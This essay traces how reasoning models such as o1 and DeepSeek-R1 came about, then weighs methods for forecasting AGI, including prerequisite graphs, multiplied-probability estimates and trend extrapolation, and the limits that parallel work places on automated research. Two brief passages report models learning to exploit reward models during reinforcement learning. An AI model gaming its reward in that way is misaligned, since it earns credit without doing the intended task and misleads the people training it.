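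R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero's score.

### What was ready by 2022?

Most of the obvious prerequisites are at least two years older than o1:

| Candidate prerequisite | When a version existed |
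|---|---|
| Problems with checkable answers | Decades earlier |
| Reinforcement learning software for language models | 2019, when OpenAI finished its first language project with human feedback |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps | 2022 |
| Training a model on its own correct solutions | 2022, in a method called STaR |
| A strong base model | 2020 for GPT-3, August 2022 for GPT-4 |

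STaR is already close to R1-Zero. In STaR, a model attempts problems, researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. But *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports that older methods of this general kind stopped improving the model after a few cycles.

OpenAI had some version of everything in the table by August 2022, and o1 came 25 months later. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, described part of what happened in between in the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on reinforcement learning in about 2021. The evidence gradually got stronger, and Brown found it conclusive in October or November 2023. OpenAI then invested heavily in scaling up the method and announced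 o1 ten or eleven months later.

If those last months were normal working time, 14 or 15 months remain unexplained. Perhaps something in the table existed by 2022 but wasn't good enough yet, or people needed that long to find a recipe that worked.

### How good did the base model have to be?

Brown thinks reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and compares the idea to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The formula for GRPO gives one reason. If all 16 solutions sampled for a problem are wrong, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

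Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct solution. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one group in 600 will. A weak base model can still learn, but it needs far more attempts, so a better base model and more computing power can partly substitute for each other.

DeepSeek's early experiments fit this. Reinforcement learning failed to improve AIME scores for a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion, whose longer answers tended to become repetitive. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that it worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, so size was not the only thing that mattered.

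*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested how early in pretraining reinforcement learning can start. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on school word problems from about 2% to 18% when the model had 1 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-2, and had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. Some of these early runs produced no improvement. In a similar experiment with chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found limited gains from weakly pretrained models, and a model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted how well it did afterwards. So there may be no sharp threshold at which reinforcement learning starts to work. Brown's pigeon comparison is too pessimistic about small gains on easy problems, but a model that solves 18% of school word problems is far less capable than o1.

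Gandhi and colleagues looked for a more specific requirement. They applied the same training to two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon a failing approach, set smaller goals and work backwards from the target. So Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed these habits, while examples filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at about 30–35% accuracy. Llama also caught up after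 further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen to emphasise the habits.

*OctoThinker*, a study of the same two model families, came to a similar conclusion. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one recipe greatly improved Qwen but "failed entirely" on Llama, which had seen less reasoning-heavy text late in its pretraining. This failure doesn't apply to every Llama model and task. In a later experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, which could already solve 46% of a set of 500 maths problems, improved to 59%.

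If these habits were what earlier base models lacked, somebody could have supplied them in 2022. Gandhi and colleagues used a 2024 model to write their examples, but people could have written some by hand, and the answers in them didn't have to be right. In that case, the obstacle would have been that nobody knew such examples were worth writing.

### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

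If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, the base model limits how good a reasoning model can be, however early researchers find the training recipe. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

The trained models did better on one attempt, but their base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 easy-looking problems that it hardly ever got right, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound argument.

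Reinforcement learning seemed to make a model's existing good solutions more common without making new ones possible, and the model lost some rare solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few words can account for most of the difference in performance between a base model and its RL-trained version. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Merely making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

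With 256 attempts each, the mixture also solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5% against 61.4%. This suggests that most of the ability was already in the base model. However, each borrowed token changes all the text that follows, and the base model couldn't produce the right ones by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own most likely token at the same places, performance recovered much less. Sampling that favours the base model's most likely solutions, without any training, gave no consistent gain on AIME.

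Yue and colleagues' limit may apply only to the usual form of reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attribute it to problems the model never solves, which GRPO can't learn from. In each of three rounds, they took 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could do and trained it on a teacher's solutions before applying reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, and in 2022 no reasoning model existed to act as one.

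To explain when o1 appeared, we need to know whether the base models of 2022 could already solve the problems occasionally, such as once in 256 attempts. Whether such rare solutions count as an ability matters less, though they are of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. If the 2022 models could produce them, the training recipe was the binding prerequisite, and finding it sooner would have produced a reasoning model sooner. Researchers could check by giving a 2022 model 256 attempts at each problem and then training it as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero.

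### What took so long?

Computing power for the final run was probably not the obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and generating a token and then training on it takes about eight operations per parameter. If R1-Zero's solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a generous guess, the whole run would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² operations, or 5% of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. The same run on a model that used 175 billion parameters for every token, as GPT-3 did, would have needed about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. The actual requirement would be higher, because chips are less efficient when they generate text and because failed experiments also use compute.

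The length of the solutions was a more serious problem. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of competition problems from 2024. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, including the question. That limit might have ruled out GPT-3 however good its answers were, but the table above doesn't include the ability to handle long texts.

People also had good reasons to try more complicated methods first. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of the working, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was right. It also tried the kind of search that had worked for the board game Go, but a text can continue in far more ways than a game can. It avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes over a long training run. In 2022, checking only the final answer may have looked too crude, even though it looks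 like the obvious choice now.

Brown thinks better base models, which also made experiments faster, were only part of the explanation. Many researchers at OpenAI saw reinforcement learning as a way to learn more from limited data, rather than as a way to get better answers by having the model write more. Even after the results of late 2023, people there disagreed about how much computing power to take from other projects. One colleague left for a competitor before the announcement, thinking that OpenAI was overrating the method. The competitor changed its whole research agenda afterward.

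The other companies followed quickly. DeepSeek announced an early version of R1 in November 2024, Alibaba released a reasoning model a week later, and Google had one in December, according to *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two or three months is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing. DeepSeek had already published GRPO earlier in 2024, so it was working on something similar before it saw o1. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have released a reasoning model within about a year, though o1's success surely made it easier for the others to justify the cost.

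### Did reasoning models need human feedback?

R1-Zero's reasoning training used no human ratings, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this kind of training as "dispensing with the need for human feedback". R1 did use a reward model for preferences, but only in the last 400 steps of its final stage, because longer use encouraged R1 to exploit it. Even then, the helpfulness comparisons came from another model. Preferences helped make R1 a pleasant assistant but contributed almost nothing to its mathematics. The final stage raised its score on a test of chatbot responses from 62% to 88%, but its AIME score only from 78% to 80%.

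The two lines of work did share tools. GRPO simplifies PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, by removing the second large network that PPO needs to estimate future rewards. Researchers had spent years making PPO work on language models and had already solved many of the practical problems. But PPO came from work on games and robots, so a team interested only in reasoning could have borrowed it directly, with some delay.

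R1-Zero may have picked up some of its habits from OpenAI's models through its training data. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it used for DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers written by those models, which had learned from human feedback. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B partly addresses this concern. Alibaba released that model a month before o1 became public, so it can't have learned from o1's reasoning, but it could still have learned from ChatGPT's answers.

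### From prompts to training

Schiestle and Imbrie see o1 as an example of a wider pattern. They distinguish a model from a compound system, which combines a model with parts that its training didn't shape, such as a prompt template or a search tool. Either can lead to a new version of either, which gives four pathways:

| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | Recurrent networks to transformers |
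| Model | System | Language models to prompting techniques |
| System | System | Simple document search to more elaborate versions |
| System | Model | Chain-of-thought prompting to o1 |

In the last pathway, people first get a result by prompting or combining models, and developers later train a single model to produce it. Before o1, users could get step-by-step reasoning by asking for it, and OpenAI then trained o1 to do it by default.

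Their other main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The 2016 version used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and both began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used one network for both jobs and learned only by playing itself. After training for 72 hours on far fewer chips, it beat the earlier program 100 games to none.

Schiestle and Imbrie conclude that people outside the leading laboratories can contribute to advances in models because anyone with access to one can experiment with prompts. They suggest that developers might next train models to reread a question, another trick that began as a prompt. They seem right about where ideas can come from, but this doesn't show that developers needed the prompt before they could build o1.

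Chain-of-thought prompting gave researchers an early sign that models do better when they write out their working. So did majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. In *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown (2026) notes that voting raised the maths model Minerva's score from 33.6% to 50.3% on one test, but that the gains stopped before 100 solutions. Voting was a poor substitute for training on harder problems, as it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 solutions to each problem.

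OpenAI was working on reinforcement learning before chain-of-thought prompting became known, and didn't have conclusive results until well over a year afterwards. Publishing the technique a year earlier would have led to o1 sooner only if it had changed what the team tried. It might have, since many of them were not yet thinking about longer answers. But R1-Zero needed only a short instruction to reason before answering, and a team capable of that training could easily have come up with the instruction on its own.

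## Can anyone tell in advance which steps are necessary?

By 2022 OpenAI had some version of every obvious ingredient of a reasoning model, but nobody could tell whether they were good enough or whether any were missing. Forecasting the ingredients of more powerful AI is even harder, because nobody has built such a system yet.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) tried to identify the necessary steps in advance with a prerequisite graph. They wanted governments and the public to know which advances would make many others possible, so that people could debate the consequences before they arrived. They called these advances canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

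### A graph of what machines lacked in 2021

Their milestone was high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities that paid work requires. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what mainly kept the machine learning of the day from reaching it. Cremer and Whittlestone then turned these limitations into milestones. For example, a complaint that machines couldn't reason about causes would become a node for causal reasoning. They recommend asking about limitations because experts encounter them every day, whereas few people have expertise in what a future machine will require.

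An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow more progress on B, and it can also mean that B strictly requires A. In one chain, handling abstract concepts leads to accounting for things nobody can observe, which leads to reasoning about causes. Ideally, a varied group of experts would debate the arrows and vote if they couldn't agree. Cremer and Whittlestone drew this graph by themselves as an illustration and describe it as far from definitive.

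A milestone can qualify as a canary in two ways. It may have arrows to many later milestones, or it may be a bottleneck, the only way to reach something very important. Cremer and Whittlestone leave the exact threshold to the experts' judgement but suggest setting it low, because a false alarm costs less than a missed warning. They found three candidates:

| Canary | What it means | What it should unlock |
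|---|---|---|
| Representations that bind variables | Keeping the separate features of an input apart, so that the system can recombine them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing, recognising and reusing knowledge | Learning from changing data, continual learning, revising old interpretations |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

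Neither rule uses dates, so the milestone with the most arrows in the graph could still have years of float. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest adding timescales in future work. The bottleneck rule comes closer to finding strict requirements, but using it requires knowing that no other route exists, which is very hard for a technology nobody has built.

They also warn that such a map might speed up the research it is meant to monitor, because experts who discuss it may notice which projects matter most. They think the benefits of public debate probably outweigh this risk. Researchers already have rough maps in mind when they choose projects, so they may learn little from a published one. The risk is greatest if the map correctly identifies a bottleneck that few people had noticed. A wrong map might slow research down by leading people to work on tasks with plenty of float.

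### What had happened by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it.

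Models can also complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

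Against these results, the graph looks like this:

| Milestone | State in late 2026 | Was the supposed prerequisite met? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Reached by about 2020, with GPT-3 | Unclear, because nobody tested for variable binding first |
| Mathematical reasoning | School competition problems in 2024, famous open problems in 2026 | Unclear for the same reason |
| Flexible memory | Models can write notes and reread them | Met on a loose definition |
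| Continual learning | Most models keep the same parameters while people use them | Long tasks arrived without it |
| Positing unobservables | Models can discuss numbers and intentions, but the definition concerns visual scenes | Depends on the test |

Developers got models to do advanced mathematics by training transformers on a lot of text and then rewarding correct answers, without first building a component for variable binding. If binding was necessary, the models must have learned it during training. A defender of the graph can therefore say that developers met the prerequisite without noticing, and a critic can say that they bypassed it.

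A proof by a model can't settle whether mathematics requires variable binding. If success in mathematics counts as evidence that the model has variable binding, the arrow from binding to mathematics can never turn out to be wrong. A fair test would need a measure of binding chosen in advance. A model that failed on that measure and still solved hard mathematical problems would refute the arrow. Cremer and Whittlestone's definitions are too loose for such a test, although they say their method should be judged by trying it and tracking its predictions.

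Concept formation is just as hard to check. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but not whether Claude formed a new concept or combined familiar ones in a proof too long for anyone to read.

The long tasks are better evidence of a bypass. Models can keep track of their work in notes and files, which is clumsier than continual learning but evidently good enough for many software tasks. Somebody in 2021 might reasonably have expected a machine to need continual learning before it could do a job that takes a person several days.

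The order of events was also hard to foresee. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, points out that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, even though companies were training their models for both, and attributes this to coincidence. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for that autumn's discoveries. A system can therefore help prove the Riemann hypothesis without matching an average adult at everything paid work requires.

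Proving the Riemann hypothesis was also a kind of canary. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who calls it the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Unlike Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries, it isn't needed to build a more powerful system. But everyone can agree on whether the hypothesis has been proved, which makes it a much better milestone than "flexible memory".

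Even so, people were bad at predicting when the proof would come. Yudkowsky noted that one week before it appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. At a dinner the evening before it appeared, someone asked Aaronson whether it would take several more years, and he advised against being sure, because AI had already proved a weaker result about the same problem. One of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had dealt with such a weaker version, so anyone who treated that as the warning had 45 days' notice. Cremer and Whittlestone's plan depends on having time to act between a canary and the development it warns of, and 45 days is not much time to consult the public or pass a law.

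### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

Another approach is to list the necessary steps and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of what people can, but their definition is more demanding. The AI must be in wide use by 2043, doing almost any valuable job for no more than a person would charge. They set the limit at $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot.

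They estimated ten probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. The steps fall into three groups:

| Group | Steps and estimates | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Suitable algorithms (60%), learning faster than people do (40%) | 24% |
| Machines | Low enough running costs (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), enough chips and power (46%) | 4.4% |
| No serious disruption | From regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%), depressions (95%) | 38% |

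Multiplying the three products gives 0.4%. Running costs reduce this figure the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain to estimate how much computation an AGI would need. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain and expected them to improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years.

Breakthroughs in mathematics don't refute this estimate, which would still be only 1.7% if both steps in the first group were certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected spectacular progress that would fall short of their definition, including machines with human-level intelligence that cost too much for most jobs.

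They discuss two better-known weaknesses of the calculation. The first is that multiplying the steps' probabilities ignores alternative routes. Suppose that if AI never learns faster than people do, developers still have a 50% chance of succeeding, perhaps by letting one system learn a job slowly and then copying it. The chance of getting past that step rises from 40% to 70%, and the total rises to 0.7%. If each of the five steps in the first two groups had an alternative with the same odds, the total would be about 7%.

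Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept their steps general. This is a good answer for the first step, since "suitable algorithms" covers every possible algorithm. It is less convincing for the second, because a slow learner that developers can copy might be good enough.

The other weakness is that steps can share causes of success or failure. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is 17%, nearly all of it from the easy case. A careful forecaster would estimate 60% for the first step, 75% for the second assuming the first succeeded, and 84% for the third assuming the first two did, with later estimates approaching 90%.

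Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did adjust their estimates in this way. For example, they assumed chip factories and power plants would be built faster than they would otherwise have expected. Some of their adjustments reduce the total, since they thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely. But they seem to have given too little weight to how early the technical steps might succeed. If these were complete by 2030, a war or depression would have to cause a 13-year delay to prevent AGI by 2043, so early success would make most of the last group's risks much less important.

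### Forecasting without a list of steps

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives very different odds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development by much, sometime in 2027 a company will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

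Part of the gap comes from the choice of milestone. The AI Futures Project's milestone includes all white-collar work but doesn't require cheap robots or a wage limit. Removing the "machines" group from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation raises their total from 0.4% to 9%. Also removing regulation and delays caused by AI raises it to 14%. The comparison is rough because each of their estimates depended on the steps before it. Still, 14% by 2043 is far below 35–65% before 2028, so the two teams also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

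Lifland and colleagues mostly extend recent trends instead of listing prerequisites. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model that they adjusted to fit the latest evidence gives February 2027. Extending a trend accounts for prerequisites that nobody has thought of, provided that people keep meeting them at the usual rate, but it can't show in advance that one of them will take ten years.

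Shared causes are a problem too, but here they make the forecasts look too certain rather than making a probability too low. Several methods depend on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress, or on what Anthropic reports about its own staff and models. Agreement among the six forecasts is much weaker evidence if one mistake could have moved most of them.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But in August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied three months later.

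Choosing the milestone was also difficult. The group used to forecast when programming would be automated from the trend in METR's task lengths. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what task length would be enough for a company to give up its human programmers, or whether any finite length would be. Without knowing this, they can't get a reliable date from the trend, even if the trend itself is reliable.

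### Does the road to AGI run through language models?

Trends in language models are a poor guide to AGI if AGI will come from something else, as Byrnes (2025) expects in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, thinks language models will never become superintelligent, no matter how much their developers add to them, because they get most of their ability from imitating human text, which works quickly but limits how capable they can become.

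Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex seems to use roughly one learning algorithm throughout, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and much more powerful kind of AI that no one has discovered yet.

He thinks that once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research and at most about two years of calendar time. He says the *AI 2027* scenario implies millions of person-years for the same progress. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system.

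The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that a hard problem can still have a simple solution. Eighteen months later, his example is weaker because a language model has played a large part in solving the problem, and the first version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. His general point still holds, since a simpler proof may exist and many good ideas took a long time to find.

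The brain is good evidence that AGI doesn't require a language model, but much weaker evidence that people are close to building AGI without one. A short genome doesn't show how long people will take to work out what it builds, and Byrnes himself emphasises that decades of work haven't explained the cortex. He argues that slow progress after the breakthrough would require some ingredient that is slow to supply, and he can't see what it would be. But people have often failed to see a missing prerequisite until they tried to build the thing that needed it.

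In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) criticizes a similar argument, that AGI could come at any time because nothing seems to be left in the way. Benson-Tilsen answers that a bridge doesn't stand merely because nobody can see a reason for it to fall, and that someone has to know how to build it.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI will come from combining a number of major ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability or search, and that many of them have to be found one after another. Adding researchers hardly speeds up such a sequence, and adding compute doesn't supply the ideas. Rapid growth in compute is therefore a reason to expect AGI soon only if every other necessary input is growing too. Benson-Tilsen's median date for AGI was roughly 2075, with a 3–10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years.

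He also distrusts claims that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory or continual learning. A program that learns Go by playing against itself is using self-play, but this is much narrower than the play through which children learn. Similarly, a model's ability to reread its notes may not be enough to tick off "flexible memory" in Cremer and Whittlestone's graph.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, defended shorter timelines in Benson-Tilsen and Demski (2025), *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski's direct argument is that developers have changed their methods whenever the old ones were no longer enough, first with human feedback and then with reasoning training. They can fail at one obstacle after another and keep trying. Demski's indirect argument is that language models only need to become good enough at AI research to take over removing the remaining obstacles.

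Events since then have favoured Demski on one point. In 2025 Demski complained that a language model asked to prove a new theorem usually produced a plausible argument with a basic mistake, and that newer models only made the mistakes harder to spot. Benson-Tilsen treated poor performance on new problems as evidence that something fundamental was missing. By the end of 2026 models had solved hundreds of open problems, and Lean could catch their mistakes.

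This is weaker evidence about discovering a new kind of AI. A computer can check every line of a proof, but it can't tell whether an unpromising learning algorithm will become powerful after ten more improvements. Training small models gives researchers some feedback on an algorithm, but much less than a proof checker gives on a proof.

Opinions have shifted but not converged. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many sceptics remain. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, December 2026) still held that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

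### What this means for past ideas

These views imply very different values for the transformer, scaling laws and everything else that brought language models forward. Suppose all of it had come one year earlier:

| If this is true | Effect on the date of AGI |
|---|---|
| Language models become AGI | Up to a year sooner |
| Language models discover the method that leads to AGI | Up to a year sooner |
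| Language models only make human researchers 10% faster | About a month sooner |
| AGI comes from separate research that language models don't help | None, or later if they draw researchers away |

In the third row, researchers would get through 1.1 years' worth of work in an extra year with the tools, which saves about a month later on. This is closest to what Byrnes expects, since he compares language models to useful research tools such as search engines and programming libraries. Revenue from language models wouldn't help much either. If one graphics card is enough for training, the chips that AI companies have bought won't make the new method arrive sooner, though they would let its owners run many more copies.

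Benson-Tilsen thinks the answer depends on whether language models supplied any of the necessary ideas. If one of those ideas was next in the sequence, finding it a year early could bring the whole sequence forward by a year. If the models supplied none, their progress has been mostly irrelevant, although Benson-Tilsen still thinks their existence should shorten people's timelines somewhat.

Language models could also set the date of AGI without being necessary for it. Suppose people working without them would find the new method in 2045, but language models find it in 2030. Losing language models would then delay AGI by 15 years, and getting them a year late would delay it by about a year. If people would have found the method in 2031 anyway, losing language models would delay AGI by only one year, and no idea behind them could have brought AGI forward by more than that.

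## Can more research effort shorten a chain of dependent steps?

Benson-Tilsen expects extra researchers to do little for a long sequence of ideas that people have to find one after another. Computer scientists face the same problem when they divide a calculation among many processors, and they describe it with two quantities. Work is the time that all the steps together would take one person. Span is the time that the longest chain of dependent steps takes however many people help. If *p* people share the steps:

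time ≥ max(work / p, span)

Suppose a project has 100 researcher-months of work and a span of 10 months. It takes at least 20 months with five researchers and at least 10 months with ten. With 1,000 researchers it still takes at least 10 months.

An eleventh researcher may still be useful, because ten people can finish in 10 months only if all of them are busy the whole time. If everyone can do any step equally well, and nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, p researchers take at most span + (work − span) / p. That bound is 19 months with ten researchers, 13 with 30 and just over 10 with 1,000. Adding people can shorten the project until it takes only as long as its longest chain of steps. After that, finishing sooner requires speeding up the steps on that chain or finding a route with a shorter one.

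Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up part of a chain. If steps that fill a share *f* of the time become *s* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If the steps that take up nine months of a 10-month chain become ten times faster, they take 0.9 months, and with the unchanged month the chain takes 1.9 months. The chain is then about 5.3 times faster, and the unchanged steps take up over half of the time. Even if the accelerated steps took no time, the unchanged steps would still take a month, so the chain could never be more than ten times faster.

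The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint. The company described this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

### Could a million automated researchers work at once?

In the simplest account of an AI-driven research explosion, AI takes over AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that the usual models of this process leave out a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time.

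Doubling every input to a factory can at least double its output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can discover the same algorithm. The standard models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

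Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools people use to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. One example would be a simulator that let engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In the model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort people can put to use with current tools.

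An invented example shows why the second amount matters. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers, but also makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. The first doubling takes a year, and research speed is proportional to the number of researchers who can usefully work at once:

| Growth in usable researchers with each doubling | Time taken by successive doublings | Result |
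|---|---|---|
| 2 times (all of them are useful) | 12, 9, 6.8 months and so on | Explosion within 4 years |
| 1.67 times | 12, 10.8, 9.7 months and so on | Explosion within 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 12, 12, 12 months and so on | Steady growth |

The table shows Trammell's three cases: coordination tools can keep up with the number of researchers, fall behind but still allow a slower explosion, or improve only enough to sustain ordinary growth. In the top two rows, the doublings come ever closer together, so the arithmetic allows an unlimited number of them before the date given, though in practice something else would stop them first.

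The argument is theoretical, and Trammell presents no measurements of how fast the tools improve. Other economists have studied whether the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it. If it hasn't, Trammell agrees that there will be no explosion without more chips. If it has, the usual models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on the tools. Trammell thinks research has mostly been short of researchers, not of ways to coordinate them. If so, there is little historical evidence about where the ceiling is.

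An experiment could help find the point beyond which more research effort adds little speed. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, the extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work.

The ceiling could be very high. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump when machines replace people. But today's copies also share biases, and Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He does not conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion, and he expects automation to speed up innovation greatly either way.

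The model also deals mainly with adding researchers, but AI can make each one faster too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten people can't divide a single train of thought, but one person who thinks ten times faster finishes it in a tenth of the time. Faster thinking therefore shortens the span, except for the hours the researcher spends waiting for a computer.

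### What has AI sped up so far?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of their own, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. But this ratio measures time spent, and an agent's workday may not produce much. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

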